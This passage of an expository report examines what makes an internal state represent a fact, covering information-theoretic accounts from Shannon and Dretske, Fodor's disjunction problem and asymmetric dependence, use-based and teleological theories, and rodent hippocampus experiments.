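# What it takes for an internal state to represent a fact: information, use and the source of meaning

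## What does it mean for an internal state to represent a fact?

A representation is something that stands for, or is about, something else. Maps, sentences and photographs are examples. Cognitive scientists suppose that brains also contain representations, and they use what those representations are about to explain much of what people and animals do. For example, they might say that a pedestrian steps back from the kerb because something in her brain stands for an approaching cab. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, traces the idea of mental representation back to Aristotle, who compared the senses to wax taking the imprint of a signet ring, and to Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century Austrian psychologist who held that what makes a phenomenon mental is its "direction toward an object".

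There is no universally accepted definition of representation. In *Use and usability*, a joint survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) concede that no single concept may suit even all of them. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for whatever a researcher measures inside a system, such as the firing of a group of neurons or the activity of units in an artificial network, whether or not it represents anything. This lets researchers discuss such a state while disagreeing about what would make it a representation.

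### A fuel gauge and a rat

In a car's fuel gauge, a float rides on the petrol, its height sets an electric current, and the current moves a needle on the dashboard. When the needle stands midway, the gauge represents the tank as half full. Philosophers call the needle's position the vehicle, meaning the physical state that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents as being the case, here that the tank is half full. A content has a correctness condition, the condition under which the representation is accurate. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, calls this a "satisfaction condition", and on her definition a state has content if and only if it represents things to be a certain way.

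A representation's vehicle and content can vary independently. A digital display reading "50%" has the same content as a fuel gauge's needle at the halfway mark, but a different vehicle. If that needle were wired to a tank of water instead, its content would change while the vehicle stayed the same. Egan points out that whatever a representation causes, it causes through its physical vehicle.

People who don't distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content can get confused. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher of cognitive science, points out that researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks often use the word "features" ambiguously. They sometimes mean something inside the network, such as a unit or a direction in its pattern of activity, and sometimes a property in the world, such as fur or a dog's snout. Whether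 an image classifier represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Finding out which of its units do the representing, a question about vehicles, may take quite different methods.

In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) put rats in a square arena with six sandwells, one of which hid a food pellet. The correct well changed from day to day. Each rat had a chance to find it, and ninety minutes later had to go back to it from memory. Miniature microscopes recorded cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation. Many of these are place cells, which fire mostly when the animal is in one spot. The researchers looked at the ten seconds before a rat left its start box, when it might be a metre and a half from the food. Place cells for the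 correct well were more often active in that interval before trials on which the rat went straight there than before trials on which it dug somewhere else first. In a second group of rats, the researchers used light to silence the hippocampus during the wait. Rats that navigated by landmarks outside the arena then made more mistakes, while rats that had learned where to run relative to their starting point did as well as before.

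We can naturally describe the rat in the same terms as the gauge. The vehicle is a pattern of firing, its content is, for example, that the food is in the well on the left, and it is correct if the food is there. But the hippocampus has no dial marked E and F, and no driver looking at it. Philosophers disagree about whether the description is more than a convenient analogy.

### Standing for a thing and representing a fact

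To be right or wrong, a state has to represent something about its subject, for instance that the food is on the left. A state that merely stood for food could be neither, just as the word "food" on its own is neither true nor false. According to Martínez, the concept *dog* has dogs as its content, whereas the content of a perception or a belief is typically a whole proposition, such as that a cab is approaching. Concepts contribute parts to that proposition.

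A fuel gauge already has both parts. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, called them topic and comment: the gauge's topic is the tank, and its comment is that the tank is half full. The two can vary separately. A photograph of a black horse, taken from too far off in bad light, may show only a dark smudge. Its topic is still the horse, but it does not depict the horse as black, or even as a horse. In another of Dretske's cases a man sees a bush beside the path, takes it for a crouching animal and runs. His perception has a perfectly real topic, and the mistake lies in the comment. (Dretske kept the word "content" for the comment alone. Later writers mostly apply it to the whole.)

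It is therefore a little loose to say that a state represents a "fact". When the man panics, there is no fact that an animal is crouching by the path. His perception has a condition that must hold for it to be accurate, and this time the condition does not hold.

### Why error matters

If a fuel gauge's float sticks, the needle can stand at half when the tank is empty. This is misrepresentation, in which a state represents something as being so when it is not. The reading is wrong because of both what the needle's position means and how much petrol is in the tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the point with a belief that today is sunny. Whether that belief is true depends on both the weather and what the belief is about. If it had been a belief that today is hot, the same weather might have made it false.

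Most philosophers go further and treat the capacity for error as a test of whether something is a representation at all. The reason is clearest from a theory on which a state represents whatever causes it, though Martínez remarks that this theory is so simple that no one has ever held it. A red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp can put someone into the same visual state. On the simple theory, that state must mean "this wall is red, or else white and lit by a red lamp", which is true in both cases. Any further cause would add another "or" to the list, so the state could never be wrong. But a state that could never be wrong rules nothing out, and it is hard to see how it could represent the wall as being one way rather than another. According to Egan, a theory that doesn't settle which condition a state has to meet cannot count any occurrence of that state as failing to meet it.

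The other reason is that psychologists, as Shea (2018) notes in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explain successful behaviour by correct representations and failure by incorrect ones. A man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is arrives too late for his train. If the firing in a rat's hippocampus misrepresents where the rat is, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. The information a state carries does not explain success and failure in the same way. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image, who reaches left for a cup on her right. Her internal states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, and so carry as much information about it, but she gets the cup's position wrong.

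Experimenters can come close to producing such an error on purpose. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, trained mice to run along a virtual track and lick for sugar water in one zone. They then used light to activate place cells for the reward zone before the mouse reached it. On average only about fourteen of the targeted cells responded, but the mice licked more at that earlier point on the track. Activating cells for the start of the track, or cells with no preferred place, did not have this effect. The mouse's brain may have represented "this is the reward zone" when it was not. The experiment does not quite prove this, since the cells might have set off a learned habit of licking without representing the mouse's position. But a second result gives the idea some support. When the researchers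 activated the start-zone cells halfway along the track, the mice more often ran past the reward zone, as they would if they took themselves to be further back than they were.

A gauge that has never been wrong still passes the test, as long as it could be wrong. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* mentions an odd exception, a representation with the content "something or nothing", which could hardly be false. Representations that direct behaviour instead of describing the world are a more important exception. A command, for example, is never false, though Martínez counts it as defective in its own way when it should not be obeyed.

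Misrepresentation is a useful test, but it is also puzzling because whether a state is in error depends on facts outside it. A fuel gauge needle at half looks the same to the driver and has the same effect on her whether the tank is half full or empty. Shea observes that whether a pattern of neural firing is correct likewise depends on matters outside the animal that seem to make no difference to how one neuron drives the next, even though correctness is supposed to help explain what the animal achieves.

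### Why anything, and why this?

Philosophers now usually distinguish two questions about representation. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all. The content question is why a representation represents one thing rather than another.

Everyone agrees that river pebbles are not representations and that some of the activity in the brain's visual pathways probably is. Martínez lists cases in between that divide the experts: the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, the chemical signalling by which bacteria gauge their own numbers, and activity in early visual areas. Dretske counted fuel gauges, tachometers and even doorbells as representations, because their function is to indicate how something stands. Stricter theorists call a state a representation only if attributing content to it explains something that a purely causal account would not.

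Even when it seems settled that an internal state represents something, it can remain unclear what it represents. If a rat's neural activity in the start box represents something about the wells, it might represent where the food is or where the rat is about to go. Comparing correct with incorrect trials cannot decide between these, because on a correct trial the rat is about to go where the food is. The first trial of the day is more telling, since the rat cannot yet know which well holds the pellet. Gobbo and colleagues found that on that trial, activity for the rewarded well was roughly at chance, while activity for the first well the rat would visit was substantially above chance, which favours the view that the activity represents the rat's destination.

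Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, found something similar in a region at the front of the brain, in rats that ran between water wells along a two-metre track. They trained a decoder, a statistical procedure that guesses the rat's destination from the firing of its neurons, on correct trials, and then applied it to the start of trials on which the rat went wrong. It identified the mistaken destinations as accurately as the correct ones. Disturbing the region as the rat set off made errors more common. Suppose a rat heads for well seven by mistake. If the firing means "the water is at well seven", it is a misrepresentation. If it means "I am heading for well seven", it is true. If it means "go to well seven", it is a bad instruction and neither true nor false. We therefore can't say whether the rat's brain has misrepresented anything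 without first answering the content question. Perhaps for this reason Shea declines to separate the two questions and looks for a single account that answers both.

### Borrowed meaning and two senses of "intrinsic"

The fuel gauge gets its meaning from the engineers who built it to track petrol and the drivers who read it that way. Such meaning is derived, like the meaning of printed words. A state has original meaning if its meaning doesn't come from any other mind. It seems that some meaning has to be original. On the obvious account, the word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats. But Shea argues that the thoughts cannot get their meaning in the same way without starting a regress. The philosophers John Searle and Daniel Dennett disagreed about whether a machine's states could ever have original meaning.

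Writers often call original meaning "intrinsic", which can be confusing because the word is also used for meaning that depends only on the system's present internal make-up, not on its surroundings or past. Philosophers call this second kind of content "narrow". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, influential arguments have persuaded many philosophers that most ordinary content is not narrow.

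Imagine two rats that are now identical, neuron for neuron. One learned its way around an arena in Edinburgh, the other around an exact copy in London. The same pattern of firing now occurs in both. A philosopher who thinks that meaning depends on history will hold that the first rat's state is about a well in Edinburgh and the second rat's is about a well in London. Each state's meaning is intrinsic in the sense of being original, because it doesn't come from anyone else. But the rats' insides alone don't fix these meanings, since the insides are the same and the meanings differ. Teleological theories, which derive content from what a part was selected to do, take this position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their proponents want an account of original meaning but allow that two beings who match exactly "from the skin in" can differ in what their states refer to.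 However, if a system's present make-up does settle its meaning, that meaning cannot come from an outside mind.

Recent work that calls meaning intrinsic usually uses the term in the second, stronger sense. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) applies integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, and concludes that the meaning of an experience is the same whether or not anything in the environment corresponds to it. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts a string of bits, which means nothing until someone outside supplies a way to decode it, with conscious brain states, whose content the paper takes to be fixed by relations inside the system. Considering only outside interpreters and internal relations leaves out the possibility that the two rats' states get their meaning from the rats' history and environment, without anyone interpreting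 them.

The rest of this report takes up four questions. Is it enough for a state to carry information about a fact, or must something in the system also use that information, and how could an experimenter tell? When a state fits several facts equally well, what determines which one it represents? Can a machine's states have any meaning that its makers and users did not give them? And do the answers depend on the system's history and surroundings, on the interests of whoever is explaining it, or only on what is inside the system?

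## Is carrying information about a fact enough?

The simplest theory of representation is that an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. On this view, a pattern of firing in someone's visual cortex is about a cat for much the same reason that smoke means fire. The theory attracts philosophers who want to explain meaning in purely physical terms, because smoke carried information about fire long before anyone was around to notice. Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) called information the raw material from which minds were made.

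### Natural meaning

Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) distinguishes two senses of the verb "mean". "Those spots mean measles" uses the natural sense, and "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full" uses the nonnatural sense. A speaker can say that the three rings mean the bus is full, then add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. But it is contradictory to say that the spots meant measles and the patient didn't have measles, because if he didn't have it, the spots didn't mean measles, even if the doctor thought they did.

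Grice explained the bell's kind of meaning by people's intentions. Roughly, someone means something by a signal if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, and intends this to happen partly because the audience recognises his intention. Intentions are themselves about things, so applying the account to them would start the regress described in the previous section. That is a reason to start from natural meaning instead. But thoughts are more like the bell than the spots, since a person can think that the bus is full when it isn't.

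### How much information, and about what?

Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, from the 1940s, gives a way of measuring information. It starts from entropy, written H(X), which measures how uncertain X is before anyone has looked. If X can take several values x with probabilities p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die about 2.6. The mutual information between X and a state S is the amount by which learning S reduces the uncertainty about X, on average:

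I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S)

Here H(X | S) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once S is known. Mutual information is zero if and only if X and S are statistically independent.

Suppose a cat is present half the time, and some internal state fires 90% of the time when there is a cat and 10% of the time when there isn't. Before anyone checks the state, the uncertainty about the cat is 1 bit. If the state fires, the probability of a cat is 0.9, and if it doesn't fire, the probability is 0.1. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The state therefore carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a cat is present.

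If we swap firing and silence, the state fires on 10% of the occasions with a cat and 90% of those without. The mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can predict cats as well as before. But if the rest of the system still treats firing as a sign of a cat, it will be wrong nine times out of ten. The mutual information doesn't determine whether firing means "cat" or "no cat", so it can't determine which firings are errors. The prism glasses in the previous section raised the same difficulty.

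Mutual information also leaves out what the information is about. A state that tracked dogs with the same reliability would carry 0.53 bits about dogs. Dretske remarks that one can average the amounts of information in two messages, one that his grandmother has had a stroke and one that his daughter is getting married, but one can't average their contents. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the cat carries as much information about the state as the state does about the cat. Representation doesn't seem to be symmetrical. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, points out that one can learn about a barometer from the weather, since the barometer is probably low in a storm, but the weather doesn't represent the barometer.

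### Dretske's stricter notion

Dretske wanted to define what information a particular signal carries, not just how much. On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is the case if the probability that it is the case is 1 given the signal, and would be less than 1 without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if, given its reading, there is certain to be some.

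Dretske had three reasons for insisting on certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 likely that an animal is a cat and 0.91 likely that it is asleep would carry both pieces of information. But it might not carry the information that the animal is a sleeping cat, which might be only 0.82 likely. Second, Dretske thought that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C must carry the information that A, just as a photocopy of a perfect photocopy preserves the original text. He called this the xerox principle. It fails with a threshold below 1, because small losses at each link can add up. Third, he tied information to knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red, and no higher percentage short of 100 seems to be the point at which he would start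 to know.

The dependence also has to be lawful. If two rooms both happen to be at 72°F, a thermometer in one carries information only about that room, because its reading would have been the same if the other room had been colder.

An obvious objection is that nothing in the real world is certain. A voltmeter's spring might weaken, or a prankster might tamper with the wires. Dretske replied that engineers who measure the flow of information treat some conditions, which he called channel conditions, as fixed. As long as the spring and wiring are sound, the needle's position guarantees what the voltage is. He compared this with calling a refrigerator empty although it contains air and dust. He admitted that which conditions to hold fixed is partly a practical matter. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on his theory, questions whether this covers every case, because some errors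 have no identifiable cause and persist whatever anyone does to remove them. Such errors would be a serious problem for applying Dretske's definition to brains, because a cat state that misfired at random would never count as carrying the information that a cat is present, however useful it was.

In later work Dretske called this relation indication and dropped the reference to what the receiver already knows, since knowledge is itself a state with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the revised definition says that a state of type R indicates a condition C if and only if C obtains and, under the channel conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. A state therefore can't indicate a condition that doesn't obtain. The stuck fuel gauge of the previous section has stopped indicating how much petrol there is. Dretske said that false information is no more a kind of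 information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. This is a sensible way to talk about information, but indication then can't be the same thing as representation, since the stuck gauge still represents the tank as half full.

### Too many things carry information

A person's heart rate carries information about how excited she is. Green leaves carry information about past sunlight, and twelve rings in a tree stump carry the information that the tree lived for twelve years. If carrying information is enough, all of these are representations. Baker and colleagues don't think using the word this broadly is a mistake, but they note that the word then doesn't pick out anything special about brains or robots. The broad use also implies that causes represent their effects, as well as the reverse.

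One could accept this and say that a brain differs from a tree stump only in being more complicated. Dretske was partly sympathetic. He thought that voltmeters and radios have a trace of what makes minds distinctive, and that people differ from them in how they process and use the information they receive. Fodor was willing to say that tree rings represent a tree's age only through the interests of someone who looks at them.

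Even a state that clearly is a representation carries information about too many things for information alone to settle what it represents. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound carries both. But a person can believe that the bell is ringing without having any belief about the button. In the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, some cells respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Baker and colleagues observe that such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of visual texture, and the information view gives no reason to choose between them.

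Dretske's solution was to identify a state's content with the most specific information it carries. Cohen's *Information and Content*, a survey of such theories, states the rule that a state has a certain content only if it carries that information and no other information from which it follows. This excludes the button, because the information about the button follows from the information about the bell. But Cohen shows that the rule fails when two facts always go together by law. Suppose it is a law of nature that all and only aardvarks are burrowing African mammals that eat termites at night. Then "there is an aardvark" and "there is a burrowing African mammal that eats termites at night" each follow from the other. The rule therefore excludes both, and no state could mean either.

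### "Cat or fox"

Fodor's main objection, the disjunction problem, concerns error. (A disjunction joins statements with "or".) The previous section described this problem for the theory that a state represents whatever causes it. The problem remains if we measure information instead of listing causes, as an added detail in the cat example shows.

Suppose there is a cat on fifty of a hundred occasions, a fox on five and neither on the other forty-five. The state fires for forty-five of the cats and, because foxes look like cats in poor light, for all five foxes, but never otherwise. These are the same rates as before, 90% with a cat and 10% without, so the state still carries 0.53 bits about whether there is a cat. But it carries about 0.76 bits about whether there is a cat or a fox. The case is even clearer on Dretske's stricter standard. Given that the state fires, the probability of a cat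 is 0.9, which isn't enough, while the probability of a cat or a fox is 1. So if a state represents what it carries the most information about, or what it indicates, this one means "cat or fox" and is correct when a fox sets it off. Fodor remarked that correlations may be more or less reliable, but that there are no "miscorrelations".

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between a philosopher and an AI alignment researcher, raises the same problem for research on artificial neural networks. Suppose a researcher looking for a network's representation of horses finds a pattern of activity that occurs for horses but also for cows at night. The pattern might mean "horse or cow at night", or it might mean "horse" and the network might be mistaking cows for horses in the dark. The correlation is the same in both cases. A reader commenting on the dialogue suggests looking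 at what the network predicts next. If it confidently predicts a horse's coat when the light comes on, it has made a mistake, but if it gives even odds to brown fur and black-and-white spots, the broader meaning fits better. This test seems promising, but it relies on how the network uses the pattern as well as on the information the pattern carries.

### Lessons and good conditions

Dretske's first answer was that only some occasions count towards a state's meaning. A child learns what birds are from examples and corrections, until one of her internal states responds selectively to the information that a thing is a bird. This training fixes what the state means. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still means "bird", so she is wrong.

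Fodor thought this hopeless, because learning has no clear end after which errors become possible, and because the account doesn't explain how an innate representation could be false. His more serious objection concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose that a child has learned to recognise cats without ever meeting a fox, and the next day a fox at dusk sets off her "cat" state. Presumably a fox at dusk would have set it off during the lessons too, so the lessons connected the state with things that are either cats or foxes. Dretske couldn't easily dismiss this appeal to what would have happened, because he held that someone who learns the word "water" from one liquid, on a planet that also has an indistinguishable one, has a concept that covers both.

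If we add that the teacher would have corrected the child had a fox appeared, then the teacher's intention to teach "cat" determines the meaning. But the theory was supposed to explain meaning without relying on a mind that already has it. Dretske later turned to a theory based on functions.

Another proposal is that a state means whatever causes it under good conditions, such as daylight and close range, when no one mistakes a fox for a cat. Cohen objects that what counts as good conditions depends on what the state means. A microscope is useful for detecting a paramecium, a single-celled organism, but useless for detecting an aardvark. It seems one must know what a state means before one can say which conditions reveal its meaning.

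### Fodor's repair

Fodor's own theory, asymmetric dependence, starts from the idea that errors depend on correct uses and not the other way round. Foxes set off the "cat" state only because they look like cats, and cats set it off. But cats don't set it off because foxes do. In the fullest version, which Cohen takes from a 1990 essay, a state means "cat" if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that cats cause the state.
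2. Cats have actually caused it on some occasions.
3. If anything other than a cat causes it, that connection depends asymmetrically on the connection between cats and the state.

One connection depends asymmetrically on another if breaking the second would also break the first, but breaking the first would leave the second intact. If cats no longer set off the state, Fodor thought, foxes wouldn't either. But if the person learned to tell foxes from cats, foxes would no longer set off the state, while cats still would. The connection with foxes therefore depends asymmetrically on the connection with cats, so the state means "cat" rather than "cat or fox", and a fox that sets it off causes an error.

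The theory also covers causes that don't involve mistakes. The question "What animal says miaow?" may make someone think of cats, but it wouldn't if the thought had no connection with cats. *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998) uses the term "robustness" for the general feature Fodor wanted to explain, which is that a mental symbol keeps its meaning whatever causes it.

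Fodor added two qualifications. The laws hold only when other things are equal, so it doesn't matter that cats fail to set off the state in a dark room. And the dependence has to hold at a given time, regardless of which connection came first. A child may learn to recognise aardvarks only from pictures, so that without them no aardvark would ever have set off her "aardvark" state. But Fodor thought that once she has learned, pictures set it off only because aardvarks would.

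### Does the repair work?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports several objections. One is that an electrode in the right place could presumably set off almost any brain state, whether or not cats could also set it off. The third condition then fails, so the state doesn't qualify as meaning "cat". Experimenters have already done something similar by using light to switch on place cells in mice, as the previous section described.

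It is also unclear whether the connection with foxes depends on the one with cats. Suppose that all cats changed their appearance overnight. They would no longer set off the state, but a fox that looked the way cats used to look still would. Both connections depend on a certain look, or on the pattern of light it produces on the retina, so perhaps the state means that pattern. Many different sights and sounds can make someone think of a cat, but the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this only changes the problem. Breaking the connection with any one of them leaves the rest intact, so there may be no single connection on which all the others depend, and then the theory assigns no meaning. Fodor gave two reasons why his theory doesn't imply that mental symbols mean patterns of stimulation. *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) disputes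 his reasoning.

Another difficulty arises when someone can't tell two things apart. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a person can't distinguish them, anything that stopped jadeite from setting off her "jade" state would stop nephrite too, and vice versa. The dependence is symmetrical, so her state can't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". It can't mean "jade" either, because breaking the connection with either mineral would also break the connection with jade.

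Perhaps the most fundamental objection is that the theory explains things in the wrong order. If foxes can cause a particular pattern of firing only because cats can, the natural explanation is that the pattern means "cat" and people sometimes mistake foxes for cats. But then the dependence results from the meaning, so it can't be what creates the meaning.

Fodor replied to many counterexamples that he was offering only a sufficient condition. He wanted to show that a purely physical state could have a meaning, so he had to show only that any state meeting his conditions would have one, not that the states in people's heads meet them. This protects the theory from cases in which a state has a meaning without meeting the conditions, but it doesn't answer the objection about the order of explanation. It also leaves the theory of little use to a neuroscientist who wants to know what a particular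 group of cells represents, especially if the possibility of an electrode is enough to make the conditions fail. Cohen adds that the disputed cases are often very hard to judge, because it is unclear what it would mean to break one connection while holding everything else constant.

### What the information view does well

The information view remains common in machine learning, where researchers routinely call the activity in a network's hidden layers a representation of its input. Baker and colleagues think this is reasonable for many purposes. A state that carries no information about cats is a poor candidate for representing one that is in view, so measuring information is a good way to rule candidates out. It also gives experimenters something they can measure. A neuroscientist can show an animal many stimuli, record the response to each and test whether the responses depend on some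 property of the stimuli, without first settling what representation is. (The method suits perception better than imagination or hallucination, where there may be nothing in the surroundings for the responses to depend on.)

The information view also lets researchers compare representations. According to the information bottleneck principle, the best internal state for a task is sufficient, meaning that it retains all the information in the input that is relevant to the task, and minimal, meaning that it retains nothing else. If a network has to report whether a photograph contains a cat, information about the colour of the sofa is irrelevant unless it helps to detect the cat. On the information view, a state that retains the sofa's colour is still a representation, but a less efficient one. However, information is only relevant or irrelevant to a particular task, and the statistics relating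 the state to the photograph don't determine what the task is.

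## Must the information be used, and by what?

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing in the tree uses that information. A rat that carries information about where its food is can use it to go there and eat. Many philosophers therefore think that an internal state represents a fact only if something uses the information the state carries.

The main argument for this requirement is that representations are supposed to explain behaviour. Any state in a brain correlates with many things, and most of these correlations make no difference to what the animal does. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes such information as "simply along for the ride". For example, if information about a wall's texture had no effect on a rat's turning left, it doesn't help explain the turn.

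A state is used, in the relevant sense, when it affects later processing or behaviour because of the information it carries. Having an effect isn't enough on its own. Baker and colleagues point out that a stroke might change how a frog catches its prey, but not because the stroke carries information about prey. If an experimenter instead stimulates the right neurons and the frog snaps at a worm that isn't there, it snaps because states of that kind normally carry information about worms.

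### Useful, usable and used

Baker and colleagues distinguish four things that people tend to confuse. Suppose a rat is looking for cheese in a maze. One of its internal states carries information about the walls' texture if the state depends statistically on the texture. That information is useful if it is relevant to the rat's goals. Texture is irrelevant to finding the way through the maze, but it matters if the rat might climb out. The information is in a usable format if later parts of the rat's brain could extract it. The rat uses the information if that information affects what happens downstream.

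A signal can carry useful information in a format that is hard to use. The signals leaving a person's retina carry information about whether she is looking at a cat, but a simple procedure can't extract it. Neuroscientists often test for a usable format with a linear decoder, which multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Such a decoder can read off some properties of objects from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system. The stages in between put the information into a more usable format. They can't add information about the object, because processing a signal can only preserve or lose the information in it, so an account based only on the amount of information leaves out this change in format.

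However, whether a format is usable depends on what is using it. The rest of the person's visual system can evidently use her retina's signals, even if a linear decoder can't. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for people who have the key.

They use these distinctions to sort researchers' ideas of representation into three levels. Level 1 is the information view. At Level 2, the information must also be useful or in a usable format, so that it could contribute to the system's success. At Level 3, the system must actually use it. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system may carry information about the motion of single dots or small clusters. All of these count as representations at Level 2, but only those that contribute to the monkey's decision count at Level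 3.

Level 3 also gives a better account of the person in prism glasses. Her visual system contains the information in a usable format, but the system that guides her arm responds to it as if she weren't wearing the glasses. Baker and colleagues call this "misuse". An experimenter who looked only at the information in her visual cortex would not find it.

They do not regard Level 3 as better than the others, since each suits different research. At a computational neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster to place a sticker on a grid to show the level at which they thought about representations and the level at which they published. Answers varied, but nobody claimed to publish at a higher level than they thought, and some thought at Level 3 and published at Level 2. The poll was informal, and its participants had chosen to visit a poster on this subject, but it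 suggests that some researchers hold views about use that go beyond their published evidence. *Commentary on Favela and Machery* discusses a separate survey, in which answers scattered around "neither agree nor disagree". One study in that survey varied whether a wider network used some brain activity or the activity merely correlated with a stimulus.

### What a part is for

Several theories of representation explain use in terms of function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood, while the noise contributed nothing. A part's selected function is whatever earlier parts of its kind did that led natural selection, learning or training to keep or copy them.

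A part can have a selected function that it cannot perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose pineal gland is too damaged to secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, which is why we call the gland damaged. Some philosophers count only recent selection when assigning functions, because the ancestors of penguins flew but flight is no longer a function of a penguin's flippers.

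The American philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989) defines function by this kind of history and extends the definition to new items. If a device's function is to achieve something by producing items of a certain sort, each item inherits a function from the device, even if no earlier item was quite like it. A honeybee's dance might point to a patch of flowers that no other bee has visited, but it still has the function of getting other bees there.

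### Dretske's theory of recruitment

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, where indication is his strict notion of carrying information. A stuck fuel gauge still has the function of indicating how much petrol there is, so its reading can be wrong.

The gauge gets its function from engineers, and Dretske wanted an example in which nature supplied one. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down to the oxygen-free sediment in which they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like an error if the function of the tiny magnets is to indicate where there is no oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they have made no mistake. Dretske concluded that the case was unclear and that a state needs a history of learning to have a definite content.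 (He later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, while keeping it for content that explains behaviour.)

His 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, describes how learning might do this. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on.

1. Before training, one of the rat's internal states indicates that the light is on, but has no particular effect on the lever.
2. The rat sometimes happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food.
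3. The food strengthens the connection between the state and pressing, so that the state comes to cause pressing. This happens because the state indicates the light.
4. The state now has the function of indicating that the light is on, and so represents that it is. If something else sets it off, it misrepresents.

Dretske called the third step recruitment. It lets him say what content explains, even if a neuroscientist can trace every nerve impulse involved in pressing the lever. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates this with a thermostat. A drop in temperature below 68°F triggers the heater, but the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because someone wired it that way. Dretske called this second kind of cause a structuring cause. On his theory, what a state indicated during learning is part of the structuring cause of the animal's behaviour.

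The first of Ludwig's two main objections is that a belief isn't tied to any one kind of behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I might insult you back, hit you, plot your downfall or, if I am timid, do nothing. Dretske could reply that learning recruits a state to work together with other states, but Ludwig doubts that rewarding particular movements could give a state such a flexible role.

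The second objection is that the rat's state acquires its content too late to explain the rat's behaviour. The state acquires the function of indicating the light only by coming to cause pressing, so that function can't explain why it came to cause pressing. It came to do so because it already indicated the light, at a time when, on Dretske's theory, it didn't yet represent anything. This seems to me a real problem for Dretske's claim that content explains behaviour, but a smaller one for the use requirement.

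 For that purpose it is enough that a difference in use separates the rat's state from a tree ring.

### The user's side

Millikan's theory starts with whatever responds to a representation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and one or more users, which respond to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the producer and users to work together. When a beaver senses danger and slaps the water with its tail, it is the producer, and the other beavers that dive for cover are the users. Within a single frog, the visual system is a producer and the system that shoots out the tongue is a user.

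To find out what a beaver's splash means, we look at the past occasions when diving in response helped beavers survive, and ask what had to be true for it to help. There had to be danger nearby at the time, so a splash means that there is danger at that place and time. *Teleosemantics* applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. These responses make sense if the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake respectively.

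On Dretske's theory, the state must at some time have guaranteed the condition it represents, at least with background conditions held fixed. On Millikan's, it only has to have corresponded to that condition often enough for its users to benefit, so a beaver's tail splash could mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms. She calls the circumstances in which a part's past successes came about "Normal", with a capital N, because they needn't be usual. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though most sperm never reach one.

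Many representations belong to a system with a rule for interpreting its members. The length and direction of a honeybee's waggle run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and the other bees adjust their flight to match. The same rule also gives meaning to a dance that no bee has performed before.

### Who is the user?

Baker and colleagues define a user as whatever process or entity a representation feeds into and that performs the task in question. The frog's tongue system, for example, can be a user without understanding anything about flies. The definition therefore avoids the little person inside the head that talk of users might suggest, who reads the brain's signals and whose understanding of them would itself need explaining.

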